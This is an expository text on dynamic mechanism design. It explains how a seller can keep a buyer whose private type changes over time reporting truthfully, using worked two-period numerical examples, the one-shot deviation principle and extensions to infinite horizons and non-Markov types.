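# Incentive Compatibility in Dynamic Mechanisms: Truthful Reporting When Private Information Changes over Time

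## Types, reports and histories: the setting

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how a designer can write rules for agents who know something the designer does not. For example, a regulator cannot see a firm's costs, and a seller cannot see what a customer is willing to pay. If the designer asks an agent for this information and acts on the answer, the agent may gain by lying. Rules are incentive compatible when telling the truth is the best the agent can do.

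In the classical theory, the designer asks the agent for his private information once. Many relationships last longer, and the agent's information changes over time. Bergemann and Välimäki (2017), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, give the examples of gym memberships and mobile phone contracts. The customer knows how much he values the service now but is unsure how much he will value it later. The designer can ask for a new report in every period and use each one to predict the next, and an agent who foresees this may distort his reports from the start. Dynamic incentive compatibility is the study of rules under which he still reports truthfully in every period.

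### One sale to one buyer

A seller (the designer) faces a single buyer (the agent), who values each unit of a good at either 3 or 2. This number is his type, and it is his private information. The seller knows only that the two types are equally likely. If the buyer receives q units and pays p, his utility is θq − p, where θ is his type. This utility is quasilinear, meaning that a payment of 1 lowers it by 1 whatever his type and however much he has already paid. Supplying q units costs the seller q²/2, so her marginal cost is q. Supply is efficient when marginal cost equals the buyer's value per unit, so the efficient quantity equals his type, which is 3 units for the high type and 2 for the low.

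A seller who could see the buyer's type would sell the high buyer 3 units for 9 and the low buyer 2 units for 4. Neither buyer would get any surplus, and her profit would be 4.5 or 2, an average of 3.25. But she cannot see the type, and if she offers both packages, the high buyer takes the smaller one. Two units are worth 6 to him and cost him 4, so he gets a surplus of 2.

The seller therefore needs a menu, with a quantity q(H) and payment p(H) for a buyer who reports the high type, and q(L) and p(L) for one who reports the low type. Truth is optimal for both types when two incentive constraints hold:

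3q(H) − p(H) ≥ 3q(L) − p(L)

2q(L) − p(L) ≥ 2q(H) − p(H)

The buyer can also refuse to trade and get zero, so the left-hand side of each line above must be at least zero. These are the participation constraints, one for each type.

The high type's gain follows from these inequalities. A high buyer who takes the low type's package gets 3q(L) − p(L), which is the low buyer's utility plus q(L). Since the low buyer's utility cannot be negative, the high buyer must get at least q(L). This is his information rent, the utility above his outside option that he keeps because the designer cannot see his type. It equals the gap between the types (here 1) times the quantity sold to the low type, and does not depend on the high type's own quantity.

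Adding the two incentive constraints and cancelling the payments leaves q(H) ≥ q(L), so a truthful menu can never give the higher type less. This result rests on single crossing, the property that one more unit is worth more to a higher type at every quantity. Battaglini and Lamba (2019), in *Optimal dynamic contracting*, state it for general utility functions as a positive cross-derivative of utility in type and quantity. The name comes from the graph of payment against quantity, where a curve along which the high buyer is equally well off meets any such curve of the low buyer only once.

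A small increase in q(L) raises the surplus from a low buyer by 2 − q(L) per unit and the rent of a high buyer by 1 per unit. The two buyers are equally likely, so the seller stops where 2 − q(L) = 1, at one unit. The best menu is 1 unit for 2 and 3 units for 8. The low buyer keeps nothing, the high buyer keeps 1, and the seller earns 2.5 on average. With efficient quantities she would have to leave the high buyer 2 and would earn only 2.25. She therefore sells the low type less than the efficient quantity, to reduce the rent she must leave the high type for reporting truthfully.

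That calculation used only two of the four constraints: the low buyer must be willing to trade, and the high buyer must not want to pass for low. The other two have to be checked afterwards, and both hold. The high buyer keeps 1, so he is willing to trade, and a low buyer who claimed to be high would pay 8 for units worth 6 to him. Battaglini (2005), in *Long-Term Contracting with Markovian Consumers*, describes this two-step procedure as the classic approach to static problems. With many periods, checking the remaining constraints becomes the hard step.

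Throughout, the seller has used a direct mechanism, meaning one that asks the buyer for his type. By the revelation principle, a direct mechanism can reproduce any outcome that an agent's best behaviour produces under some other set of rules. It asks for his type and then makes the choice he would have made. Reporting truthfully is then optimal for him, so a designer can search only among truthful direct mechanisms without missing any achievable outcome. Myerson extended the principle to many periods in 1986, and *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (2026) proves a version for agents who also take unobserved actions.

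### The same buyer in every period

Now suppose the two parties trade repeatedly. At the start of each period, the agent learns his current type and reports a type, which may be false. The rules then set a quantity and a payment based on this report and all earlier ones. The part of the rules that sets quantities is called the allocation rule.

The type follows a Markov process, a random process whose next value depends on the past only through the current value. With two types, two transition probabilities describe the process completely. In the example used in the following sections, a type stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. The type's persistence is the strength of its tendency to stay the same. In this example, the influence of today's type fades quickly. A buyer whose type is high today has a high type next period with probability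 0.8, in two periods with probability 0.68, and in ten periods with probability 0.503, which is close to the long-run probability of 0.5.

*Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations of truthful reporting in a Dynamic Social Choice Problem* (2026) notes that any dynamic model satisfies the Markov assumption if the modeller defines the type richly enough, for instance by including past values in it. The type can also be a belief rather than a taste. In one example from Bergemann and Välimäki's survey, an employer gradually learns how productive a worker is, and the employer's type is a belief about that productivity. This belief changes only in periods of employment, so the decision to employ the worker affects how the type evolves. A richer type may have several dimensions, however, and Battaglini points out that such types have no natural order, which the argument about the high and low buyer relied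 on.

Single crossing alone does not guarantee that order over time. The usual extra assumption is that a higher type's distribution over next period's types first-order stochastically dominates a lower type's, meaning that, for every threshold, it gives at least as high a probability of a value above the threshold. This holds in the example, where the high buyer will be high next period with probability 0.8 and the low buyer with probability 0.2. A high type thus wants more today and also expects to want more tomorrow. If types usually flipped instead, a buyer with a value of 3 would want today's supply more than a buyer with a value of 2, but would expect to want tomorrow's less. Which of them had the greater taste for a long contract would then depend on the contract, as Battaglini observes.

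How far the problem differs from a single sale also depends on persistence. Laffont and Tirole (1988) summarise two extreme cases that earlier work had settled. If each period's type is independent of the last, the designer's best contract is efficient from the second period on, because at signing the agent knows no more than she does about later periods. If the type never changes, her best contract repeats the one-sale menu. A persistence of 0.8 lies between the two, so the agent knows something about his future types but not everything.

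Future payoffs may count for less than present ones, so each period's payoff is multiplied by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, once for every period of delay. *Dynamic mechanism design* (Yoon, 2021) allows δ = 1 (no discounting) as long as the number of periods is finite; over an infinite horizon, the undiscounted sum of payoffs might not exist.

### Commitment

None of this works unless the designer can commit, meaning that she fixes the rules for the whole relationship at the outset and keeps to them whatever she learns. Suppose instead that she cannot commit, that the buyer's type never changes, and that there are two periods. The seller offers the best one-sale menu in the first period and is free to make any offer in the second. A high buyer who tells the truth keeps 1 in the first period. The seller then knows his type and charges him 9 for 3 units, so he keeps nothing in the second.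 If he claims to be low, he also keeps 1 in the first period, but the seller takes him for a low buyer and offers him 2 units for 4, so he keeps another 2. He gets 3 in total by lying and only 1 by telling the truth, so the menu no longer elicits the truth.

Baron and Besanko (1987), in *Commitment and Fairness in a Dynamic Regulatory Relationship*, also trace the problem to a regulator who cannot commit and so has an incentive to exploit whatever the firm reveals.

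Models usually assume different levels of commitment from the two sides. In Battaglini's model, the seller must honour the contract, but the buyer may leave in any period. Battaglini supports this assumption with evidence from life insurance, where term contracts, which make up 37 percent of ordinary policies, bind the insurer but let the customer switch. Full commitment by the designer remains a strong assumption, but changing types make it somewhat easier to accept. Under a condition that Battaglini calls easily satisfied, the optimal contract with changing types survives even if the parties can renegotiate it whenever both agree, which is never true with constant types.

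### Two histories

A history is a record of what has happened so far. The designer's history contains the agent's reports and her own past decisions, and her rules can depend only on these. The agent's history also contains his true types, so his reporting strategy can depend on more than her rules can. For example, he may report one thing after an honest past and another after a lie, even though she cannot tell the two pasts apart.

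When several agents report, the designer must also choose how much of each agent's record the others can see. Bergemann and Välimäki observe that showing an agent less makes his incentive constraints easier to satisfy.

### Where the models came from

Two lines of work opened the subject in the 1980s, one of them on insurance. Townsend (1982), in *Optimal Multiperiod Contracts and the Gain from Enduring Relationships under Private Information*, studied an agent who wants protection against risk and whose circumstances only he observes. Battaglini notes that types in Townsend's model are independent across periods, so the agent's report reveals nothing about his future type. Green (1987) studied an economy in which only the agent observes his income. Phelan (1993), in *Repeated Moral Hazard and One-Sided Commitment*, added the agent's right to leave for another insurer.

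The other line began with regulation. Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship*, considered a firm whose privately known costs may change over time and a regulator who commits to a policy for the whole horizon. They found that the best pricing policy depends on an "informativeness measure" of how much the firm's information in one period bears on later ones. This idea is now used beyond regulation.

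Courty and Li (2000), in *Sequential Screening*, studied goods that people buy before they know what the good will be worth to them. Their 1998 working paper gives an example with airline tickets. Half of the potential buyers are leisure travellers, who value a seat at $600. The other half are business travellers, who will value it at either $1,000 or nothing, with equal probability. If the airline waits until all travellers know their values, its best price is $600, which brings in $450 per potential buyer. If it sells early, it can offer a choice between a $600 ticket without refund and a $1,000 ticket with full refund. Leisure travellers are willing to take the first, business travellers prefer the second, and revenue rises to $550. Courty and Li put the gain at a third, but that figure appears to weight the two groups equally, although half of the business buyers never fly. The correct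 gain is about 22 percent. The airline profits by asking buyers to report twice, first what kind of traveller they are and later what the trip is worth to them. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) restates the model as a direct mechanism with these two reports.

Courty and Li's model still has only one seat to allocate. Battaglini introduced a model in which a monopolist sells to the same customer in every period, over an infinite horizon, and the customer's type moves between two values.

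### The example

The running example is a two-period version of Battaglini's model. The buyer values each unit at 3 or 2, with equal probability in the first period, and his type persists with probability 0.8. Battaglini uses the same probabilities in a numerical illustration. Supplying q units costs q²/2 in each period, and there is no discounting. Because switches in the two directions balance out, the types are also equally likely in the second period. Efficient supply in each period is 3 units to the high type and 2 to the low type. This yields an expected total surplus of 6.5 over the two periods, the most any contract can achieve. The designer's profit is the surplus minus the buyer's rent.

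A direct mechanism for this buyer consists of twelve numbers, six quantities and a payment for each. Two of the quantities are for the first period, one for each report, and four are for the second, one for each pair of reports. In the first period the buyer can report either type, whatever his true type. In the second, his report can depend on his true types in both periods. This gives him 64 reporting plans, one of which is truthful in both periods.

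At the start of the second period, the designer sees one of two histories, a high report or a low one. A buyer who truthfully reported low and a buyer who lied and reported low have the same history, so they face the same terms. The truthful buyer will have a high value in the second period with probability 0.2, and the liar with probability 0.8.

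## Onward utility and the truth-telling constraint after each history

To determine whether a buyer gains by lying, we need to know the value of the rest of the relationship to the buyer. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in their paper on computing optimal mechanisms, *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design*, call this value the agent's onward utility. Economists usually call it continuation utility.

### Onward utility

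Onward utility is the agent's expected utility from now to the end, given his current type and the history, if he reports truthfully throughout. It is easiest to compute backwards from the last period, where it is the value of what he receives minus what he pays. One period earlier, it is that period's utility plus the discounted expectation of his last-period utility over his possible types. The same step gives onward utility in each earlier period.

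To write this as a formula, let i be the agent's current type and h the history of his reports. If he reports i after h, he receives the quantity q(i|h) and pays p(i|h). Let u(i, q) be the value of q units to type i, which in the example is 3q for the high type and 2q for the low type. Finally, let f(k|i) be the probability that an agent of type i today has type k next period. Then

U(i|h) = u(i, q(i|h)) − p(i|h) + δ Σ_k f(k|i) U(k|h,i)

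The sum runs over all types k, and "h,i" means the history h with the report i added. U is zero after the last period.

The agent's onward utility U(i|h) depends on his true type today and his past reports, but not on his past true types. The mechanism's terms depend only on reports, and under the Markov assumption today's type contains everything the agent knows about his future types. A buyer who reported low in the first period and has a high value in the second therefore has the same onward utility whether or not the first report was honest. *Optimal selling time with evolving private information* (2021) notes that without the Markov assumption, onward utility would depend on the sequence of true types, so there would be a separate constraint for each possible sequence of past true types.

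The recursion also works when there is no good for sale. Zhang and Conitzer give the example of a company that manages a research group using the group's annual reports. The company chooses pay and headcount, and headcount affects how much progress the group makes by next year. The probabilities f then depend on the decision as well as the type, and the decision may be random. Onward utility is still today's utility plus the expected utility from later periods.

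### The constraint

Suppose an agent of type i reports j after history h and tells the truth from then on. He receives j's quantity and pays j's price, and next period he faces the terms that follow the history h,j. His next type, however, still depends on his true type i. His expected utility is

u(i, q(j|h)) − p(j|h) + δ Σ_k f(k|i) U(k|h,j)

The incentive constraint requires U(i|h), for every history h and every pair of types i and j, to be at least what type i would get by reporting j once and telling the truth afterwards. Battaglini and Lamba point out that in this setting ruling out such single lies is enough to ensure truthful reporting.

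They then rewrite the constraint without the price, by comparing the liar with an honest agent of type j. The honest agent's onward utility is

U(j|h) = u(j, q(j|h)) − p(j|h) + δ Σ_k f(k|j) U(k|h,j)

The two agents get the same quantity at the same price, and next period they face the same terms. Subtracting this expression from the liar's utility cancels the price. What remains is the difference in how they value today's quantity, plus the difference in the probabilities they attach to each future type. The liar therefore gets U(j|h) plus these two differences, and the constraint becomes

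U(i|h) ≥ U(j|h) + [u(i, q(j|h)) − u(j, q(j|h))] + δ Σ_k [f(k|i) − f(k|j)] U(k|h,j)

U(j|h) is the onward utility of an honest agent of type j after history h. The bracketed term after it is the extra value the liar gets from j's quantity today. For the high buyer in a one-period sale, this extra value is q(L), the information rent found earlier.

The sum over k has no counterpart in a one-period sale. It arises because a type i who reports j and a true type j have different chances of becoming each type next period, so the same contract terms are worth different amounts to them. Reporting j is more attractive to type i if type i is more likely than type j to become a type with a high onward utility.

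With two types, the sum reduces to one product. A high buyer is high next period with probability 0.8 and a low buyer with probability 0.2, a difference of 0.6. The difference in their probabilities of being low is −0.6. So when a high buyer considers reporting low, the sum equals 0.6 × [U(H|h,L) − U(L|h,L)], where the bracketed term is the gap between the two types' onward utilities next period.

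The same rewriting works with a continuum of types. *Optimal selling time with evolving private information* replaces the sum with an integral and also lets the distribution of the next type depend on the designer's decision. This does not complicate the comparison, because the liar and the honest agent both receive the decision meant for j and differ only in their true types.

The number of constraints grows quickly with the number of periods and types. With two types there are two constraints after each history, so the two-period example has six. A ten-period version has 2,046, and a contract with five types and five periods has 15,620.

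### A contract that satisfies every constraint

The following contract uses the quantities that Battaglini's formula for optimal supply gives for the example.

| Period | Earlier report | If he reports low | If he reports high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 unit for 2.25 | 3 units for 8.85 |
| 2 | low | 1.25 units for 2.50 | 3 units for 7.75 |
| 2 | high | 2 units for 4 | 3 units for 7 |

The calculation starts with the second period, assuming the buyer reported low in the first. A buyer who is now low gets 2 × 1.25 − 2.50 = 0 from reporting truthfully, and one who is now high gets 9 − 7.75 = 1.25. A high buyer who claims to be low also gets 3 × 1.25 − 2.50 = 1.25. A low buyer who claims to be high pays 7.75 for units worth 6 to him and loses 1.75.

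After a high report, a low buyer gets 4 − 4 = 0 and a high buyer gets 9 − 7 = 2. The high buyer would also get 2 by claiming to be low, since he would pay 4 for units worth 6 to him. A low buyer who claimed to be high would lose 1.

These second-period utilities enter the first-period calculation. An honest low buyer pays 2.25 for a unit worth 2, losing 0.25 today. With probability 0.2 he will have a high value next period and get 1.25, an expected gain of 0.25, so his onward utility is 0. An honest high buyer gets 9 − 8.85 = 0.15 today and an expected 0.8 × 2 = 1.60 next period, for a total of 1.75. If he reports low instead, he gets 3 − 2.25 = 0.75 today and an expected 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 next period, which also totals 1.75. A low buyer who reports high gets 6 − 8.85 + 0.2 × 2 = −2.45.

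| Period and earlier report | True type | Onward utility if he tells the truth | If he lies once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 1 | low | 0 | −2.45 |
| 2, after low | high | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2, after low | low | 0 | −1.75 |
| 2, after high | high | 2 | 2 |
| 2, after high | low | 0 | −1 |

All six constraints hold. The high buyer is always indifferent between telling the truth and lying, and the theory assumes that an indifferent agent tells the truth. A seller who did not want to rely on this assumption could cut the prices of the high packages slightly. Onward utility from truth-telling is never negative, so the buyer is also willing to take part after every history.

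Under the rewritten constraint, the high buyer's rent of 1.75 has two parts. The honest low buyer gets 0, and the one unit sold to him in the first period is worth 1 more to the high buyer. In the second period after a low report, the high type's onward utility exceeds the low type's by 1.25. The high buyer's probability of being the high type then is 0.6 higher than the low buyer's, so his better prospects add 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75.

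Battaglini and Lamba treat the designer as choosing quantities and onward utilities, and the recursion then determines each price. The high buyer gets units worth 9 in the first period and expects 1.60 from the second. If he is to keep 1.75 in total, the first-period price has to be 9 + 1.60 − 1.75 = 8.85.

### What happens if the seller leaves only the one-sale rent

In a single sale the high buyer's rent was 1. Suppose the seller tries to limit the buyer's rent to 1 here as well, by raising his first-period price from 8.85 to 9.60 and leaving everything else unchanged. If the buyer tells the truth, he now gets 9 − 9.60 + 1.60 = 1. He does better by reporting low, which still gives him 1.75 because the terms after a low report have not changed.

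The higher price lowers the seller's expected profit from about 5.26 under the original contract to about 4.23, because every buyer now reports low in the first period and buys 1 unit for 2.25. If buyers had kept telling the truth, the higher price would have raised her profit to about 5.64.

A seller cannot identify the problem from the first period alone. With the higher price, the high buyer's first-period utility is −0.60 if he reports high and 0.75 if he reports low, so lying gives him 1.35 more. But lying also gives him 0.60 more in that period under the original contract, which is truthful. He tells the truth there because his second-period utility is higher after a high report than after a low one by 0.8 × (2 − 1.25) = 0.60, which exactly offsets the first-period gain from lying.

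### A high type can get less today

In a single sale, a truthful menu can never give the higher type less. This is no longer true of the first period. Adding the high buyer's first-period constraint to the low buyer's cancels the onward utilities U(H) and U(L), and in the example this leaves

q(H) − q(L) + 0.6 × [gap after a high report − gap after a low report] ≥ 0

where the gap is the difference between the high and low types' onward utilities in the second period. The gap is 2 after a high report and 1.25 after a low one, so the second part is worth 0.45. With the second-period terms unchanged, the seller could give the high buyer as little as 0.55 units in the first period, against 1 unit for the low buyer, and still get truthful reports.

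For example, let the high package be 0.6 units for 1.65. An honest high buyer still gets 1.80 − 1.65 + 1.60 = 1.75. Lying also still gives him 1.75, so he gains nothing by it. A low buyer who claims to be high gets 1.20 − 1.65 + 0.40 = −0.05, so he does not lie either. The high buyer accepts the smaller package because it gives him access to better terms next period. The contract is incentive compatible, though it would be a poor one for the seller.

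Bergemann and Välimäki describe the same difficulty in a model where the buyer reports twice but only one good is for sale. An early report gives the buyer a lottery over later outcomes, so the usual monotonicity condition has to hold only in expectation. The last period has no future after it, so the one-sale result applies again. Yoon shows for two periods that the second-period constraint is the ordinary static constraint with the first report held fixed.

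### Independent types and constant types

If each period's type is independent of the last, f(k|i) = f(k|j) for every k and the future term vanishes. A buyer who lies then expects the same future utility as one who makes the same report truthfully. The future can give a buyer a reason to lie only if later terms depend on his report.

In the example, suppose the type stays the same with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8. The seller can then offer the efficient second-period menu, 2 units for 4 or 3 units for 7, whatever the buyer reported before. This menu is worth 2 to a high buyer and 0 to a low one, so both types expect to gain 1 from it in the first period. The seller can charge for this in advance by adding 1 to both prices in the one-sale menu, making it 1 unit for 3 or 3 units for 9. Over both periods, the low buyer expects 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 and the high buyer expects 9 − 9 + 1 = 1, as in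 a single sale. A high buyer still earns a rent of 2 in the second period, but the extra 1 he paid in the first period equals the rent's expected value.

*Optimal selling time with evolving private information* finds a similar pattern in the sale of a single object when the seller chooses the time of sale. If values are independent across periods, the buyer's private information distorts the seller's decision only in the first period. Afterwards she follows the rule she would use if she could see his value. Suppose there are two periods without discounting, and each period's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A seller who could see the value would sell in the first period if it were at least 0.5, the expected value next period, but one who cannot see it sells then only if it is at least 0.75.

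At the other extreme, the type never changes. A high buyer who claims to be low will still be high next period, while an honest low buyer will still be low, so the weight on the future gap is 1. The high buyer earns the full one-period rent in each period. Under the repeated one-sale menu, he can get 1 in each period by pretending to be low, so he must get 2 in total for telling the truth. Battaglini and Lamba show that with constant types and many periods, the rent depends on the discounted sum of the quantities that the next lower type receives.

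| Probability that the type stays the same | Weight on the future gap | Second-period quantity for a buyer who reports low twice | High buyer's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In each row, the rent is the first-period rent of 1 plus the weight times the quantity in the third column. The second term uses this quantity because the gap in second-period onward utility is the static rent, which equals the quantity sold to the low type.

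The case of constant types also shows why the constraints have to hold after histories that an honest agent never reaches. If types never change, a buyer who reports truthfully is never high in the second period after reporting low in the first. A high buyer who lied in the first period does reach that history, and the value of his lie depends on the terms he then faces. The designer therefore has to specify these terms even though she expects never to use them. In their computations, Zhang and Conitzer give such impossible transitions an artificial probability so that the constraints after them still apply.

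### Moving payments between periods

A contract's quantities do not uniquely determine its payments. Suppose the seller cuts today's price by x for a buyer who reports j, and raises all of next period's prices after that report by x/δ. An honest buyer of type j gains x today and loses the same amount in present value next period, so U(j|h) does not change. The onward utilities U(k|h,j) all fall by x/δ, but the constraint multiplies them by differences in probability that sum to zero, so the future term does not change either. Next period's constraints still hold because the price rises by the same amount for every report.

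For example, the seller could charge 2 instead of 2.25 for the low package in the first period, and add 0.25 to both prices that follow a low report. An honest low buyer still gets 0 over the two periods, and a high buyer still gets 1.75 from lying. But the low buyer now gets −0.25 in the second period if his type is still low, so he would leave then if he could. This problem does not arise if the buyer instead pays early and the seller repays him later.

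Battaglini describes such changes as adding a loan to the contract, with the seller receiving money now and repaying it later. The argument requires quasilinear utility and the same discount rate for both parties. Battaglini notes that if the seller is even slightly more patient than the buyer, she no longer wants to borrow from him. She then prefers the version in which the high type's incentive constraint and the low type's participation constraint hold with equality after every history, as they do in the example.

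Payments that depend on the next report are different because a liar and an honest agent expect to make them with different probabilities. Suppose that after a low report the seller charges 7 instead of 7.75 for 3 units in the second period. An honest low buyer expects to save 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, so the seller can raise his first-period price by 0.15 and still leave him a rent of 0. A high buyer who lies pays the same extra 0.15 but expects to save 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. His gain from lying rises by 0.45, so the seller has to raise his rent from 1.75 to 2.20 to keep him honest.

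After a high report the seller has more freedom. Only the low buyer could falsely report high, and he would lose 2.45 by doing so, so his constraint has plenty of slack. Battaglini shows that the seller can even sell the production technology to a buyer who reports high. In the example, she could charge him 11.25 in the first period for 3 units and the right to produce for himself at cost in the second. He would then get 4.5 in the second period if his type is high and 2 if it is low, or 4 in expectation. His onward utility is still 9 − 11.25 + 4 = 1.75, and the seller's profit is also unchanged.

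The seller would not want to make the same offer to a buyer who reports low. In the second period, the right to produce at cost is worth 2.5 more to a high type than to a low type, twice the gap of 1.25 under the original terms. If she sold this right to the low buyer for what he would pay, a high buyer could get 1 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 2.5 by reporting low.

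## Which lies must be ruled out: single misreports and plans of repeated lying

The incentive constraint compares honesty with a single lie followed by the truth, but a buyer can also plan a pattern of lies. In the two-period example, the buyer has 64 possible reporting plans, since there are 2² = 4 ways to choose a first report for each first value and 2⁴ = 16 ways to choose a second report for each pair of values. But the contract in this example has to satisfy only six constraints.

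The buyer knows his first value when he makes his first report, so we can look at the high buyer and the low buyer separately. Each has eight plans, because he has two possible first reports and four ways of reporting afterwards. The table gives the expected utility of each plan under the truthful contract described above.

| First report | Reports in the second period | High buyer | Low buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
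| high | the truth | 1.75 | −2.45 |
| high | always low | 1.75 | −2.45 |
| high | always high | 1.55 | −3.25 |
| high | the opposite of the truth | 1.55 | −3.25 |
| low | the truth | 1.75 | 0 |
| low | always low | 1.75 | 0 |
| low | always high | 1.40 | −1.40 |
| low | the opposite of the truth | 1.40 | −1.40 |

The high buyer gets 1.75 from reporting honestly and the low buyer gets 0, and neither can get more from any other plan. Listing every plan quickly becomes impractical as periods are added. A three-period contract has 14 constraints and 16,384 plans. With ten periods, the number of plans has 616 digits.

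### Why single lies are enough

The one-shot deviation principle makes it unnecessary to check every plan of repeated lying. A one-shot deviation is a single misreport followed by truthful reporting from then on. If the number of periods is finite, types follow a Markov process, and no one-shot deviation benefits the agent after any history, then no plan of lies does either.

The proof starts with any plan that contains lies and removes them, beginning with the last period in which the buyer lies. He tells the truth after that period, so each lie in it is a one-shot deviation. By the constraint for that history, he does at least as well from that point if he tells the truth instead. Earlier periods are unaffected, so the whole plan is worth at least as much as before. Once he has replaced every lie in that period, the same argument applies to the last period that still contains a lie, and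 so on until the plan is honest. Honesty is therefore worth at least as much as the original plan. Equivalently, if some plan beats honesty, then at some step removing a lie must lower the buyer's utility, and that lie is a profitable one-shot deviation.

For example, suppose a buyer whose first value is high reports low in the first period and high in the second, whatever his second value. His expected payoff is 1.40. The second report is a lie only when his second value is low, which happens with probability 0.2, and the lie then lowers his payoff by 1.75. Removing this lie raises his expected payoff to 1.75, and then correcting the first report leaves it unchanged.

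The proof uses the Markov assumption when it removes a lie that follows earlier lies, because the constraint is stated for a buyer who has been honest so far. Under this assumption, a buyer's past true types no longer matter, so a past liar ranks all future plans the same way as an honest buyer with the same record and current type. The constraint therefore covers both buyers.

The designer does have to check the constraints in every period. Suppose the seller changes three prices in the truthful contract:

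- After a low report, 3 units in the second period cost 8.25 instead of 7.75.
- The low package in the first period costs 2.15 instead of 2.25, so an honest low buyer still expects 0.
- The high package in the first period costs 9.05 instead of 8.85.

Both first-period constraints hold, but a high buyer gains by reporting low in both periods, which gives him 0.85 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.85. He now gets 1.55 if he is honest, which would cut his rent by 0.20, and 1.45 if he reports low once and then tells the truth. A low buyer who reports high gets −2.65. The violated constraint is in the second period, where a buyer who reported low and now has a high value gets 0.75 from the truth and 1.25 from another low report.

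The principle also extends to agents who make decisions besides what to report. *On Incentive Compatibility in Dynamic Mechanism Design With Exit Option in a Markovian Environment* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) applies it to an agent who also chooses in each period whether to leave.

### Telling the truth after a lie

A mechanism could require truthfulness in two senses. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design: A Myersonian Approach*, call a reporting strategy on-path truthful if the agent reports truthfully as long as he has always done so before. The strategy may prescribe anything after a lie. Under a strongly truthful strategy, the agent reports truthfully after every history, including those containing his own lies.

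In a Markov setting, requiring honesty to be optimal even after past lies places no further restriction on the designer. If honesty is optimal for an agent who has always been honest, it is also optimal for one who has lied, because both have the same options and preferences when their past reports and current private information are the same.

### Reporting one value at a time

The buyer has only 64 plans because he has to make his first report before he knows his second value. If he knew both values at the start and reported them together, he could assign any of four pairs of reports to each of four pairs of values, which gives 4⁴ = 256 plans, including the original 64. Economists call this case static multidimensional screening, because the agent's type has several dimensions and he reports it once.

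This better-informed buyer would not report truthfully under the contract. If he knew that his value would be high now and low later, he would get 0.15 from reporting honestly and 0.75 from reporting low in both periods. The buyer in the example does not know his second value when he makes his first report. A false low report gains him 0.60 if his second value turns out low, which has probability 0.2, and loses him 0.15 if it turns out high, because he gets 2.00 instead of 2.15. The expected gain and the expected loss are both 0.12, so he is willing to tell the truth.

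Pavan and colleagues conclude that a designer can implement more allocation rules when the agent reports each dimension before he learns the next. Any rule that is truthful for an agent who knows everything in advance is also truthful for one who learns as he goes, but the converse does not always hold.

### Relationships without a last period

With an infinite horizon, an agent can plan to lie forever. Such a plan has no last lie, so a proof that works backward from the last lie does not cover it. If payments can grow without limit, the one-shot deviation principle can fail.

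An agent's type, high or low, never changes, and the designer only pays and collects money. As long as the agent has always reported high, she pays him amounts with present values of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first time he reports low, he must return the present value of everything he has received, and he receives no further payments. A low agent who claims to be high for some number of periods and then tells the truth ends up with 0, the same as if he had always been honest. No one-shot deviation benefits him, whether at the start or after any number of lies. But if he claims to be high forever, he keeps payments with a total present value of 1.

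The usual remedy, discounting, does not help here because the repayment grows as fast as discounting shrinks it, so the distant future still matters. With a discount factor of 0.8, an agent who first reports low in period 21 must repay about 87, and the repayment grows without limit the later the first low report comes.

Pavan and colleagues close this gap in the supplement to their paper. Suppose a plan of endless lying beats honesty by ε > 0. They show that returning to the truth from a late enough period onward lowers the agent's payoff by at most ε/2. The shortened plan still beats honesty by at least ε/2, but it contains lies in only finitely many periods, and the finite argument has already ruled out a gain from such a plan.

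To show that a late return to honesty is cheap, they need limits on the payments:

- What the agent can receive, after any reports, must stay below a sequence of amounts with a finite discounted sum.
- Each payment, in either direction, may be at most proportional to the size of the reported type, plus a term whose discounted sum is finite. Types themselves must not be expected to grow faster than discounting shrinks them.

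The repayment scheme violates the limit on payments in either direction. Pavan and colleagues prove that the payments they construct from an allocation rule satisfy both limits when no one-shot deviation is profitable. In a repeated version of the running example, quantities and prices would stay within fixed bounds, so discounting alone would be enough to satisfy both limits.

### Memory longer than one period

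If types are not Markov, a past liar and an honest agent with the same record may want different things. Suppose there are three periods and no discounting. A buyer's first value is high or low with equal probability, and his second is an independent coin toss. His third value equals his first with probability 0.8, regardless of his second.

The seller lets anyone buy one unit for 3 in the third period, but some buyers acquire the right to buy it for 2. This right is worth 1 to a buyer whose third-period value is high and nothing to one whose value is low.

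- A buyer who reports high in the first period pays 0.10 and gets the right. He buys nothing in the second period.
- A buyer who reports low in the first period pays nothing. If he reports high in the second period, he gets one unit and the right for 2.50. If he reports low again, he gets neither.

After a low first report, the right is worth 0.2 on average to an honest buyer and 0.8 to a buyer whose first value was actually high. This changes what they want in the second period.

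| True first value | True second value | Utility from reporting high in period 2 | Utility from reporting low in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low (honest first report) | high | 0.70 | 0 |
| low (honest first report) | low | −0.30 | 0 |
| high (false first report) | high | 1.30 | 0 |
| high (false first report) | low | 0.30 | 0 |

A buyer who reports truthfully in the first period also does so in the second. In the first period, a low buyer expects 0.35 if he is honest and only 0.10 if he reports high. A high buyer expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70 if he is honest. If he reports low once and then tells the truth, he expects half of 1.30, which is 0.65. So every constraint that rules out a single lie after an honest past holds.

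But the high buyer can do better than honesty by reporting low in the first period and high in the second, whatever his second value is. This plan gives him (1.30 + 0.30)/2 = 0.80, compared with 0.70 from honesty. The lie that makes the plan better than honesty is in the last row of the table, and an honest buyer is never in that position.

The seller can repair the contract by dropping the 0.10 fee. An honest high buyer then gets 0.80, as much as his best plan of lies gives him. The contract is now on-path truthful but not strongly truthful, because a buyer who lied in the first period still gains by lying in the second.

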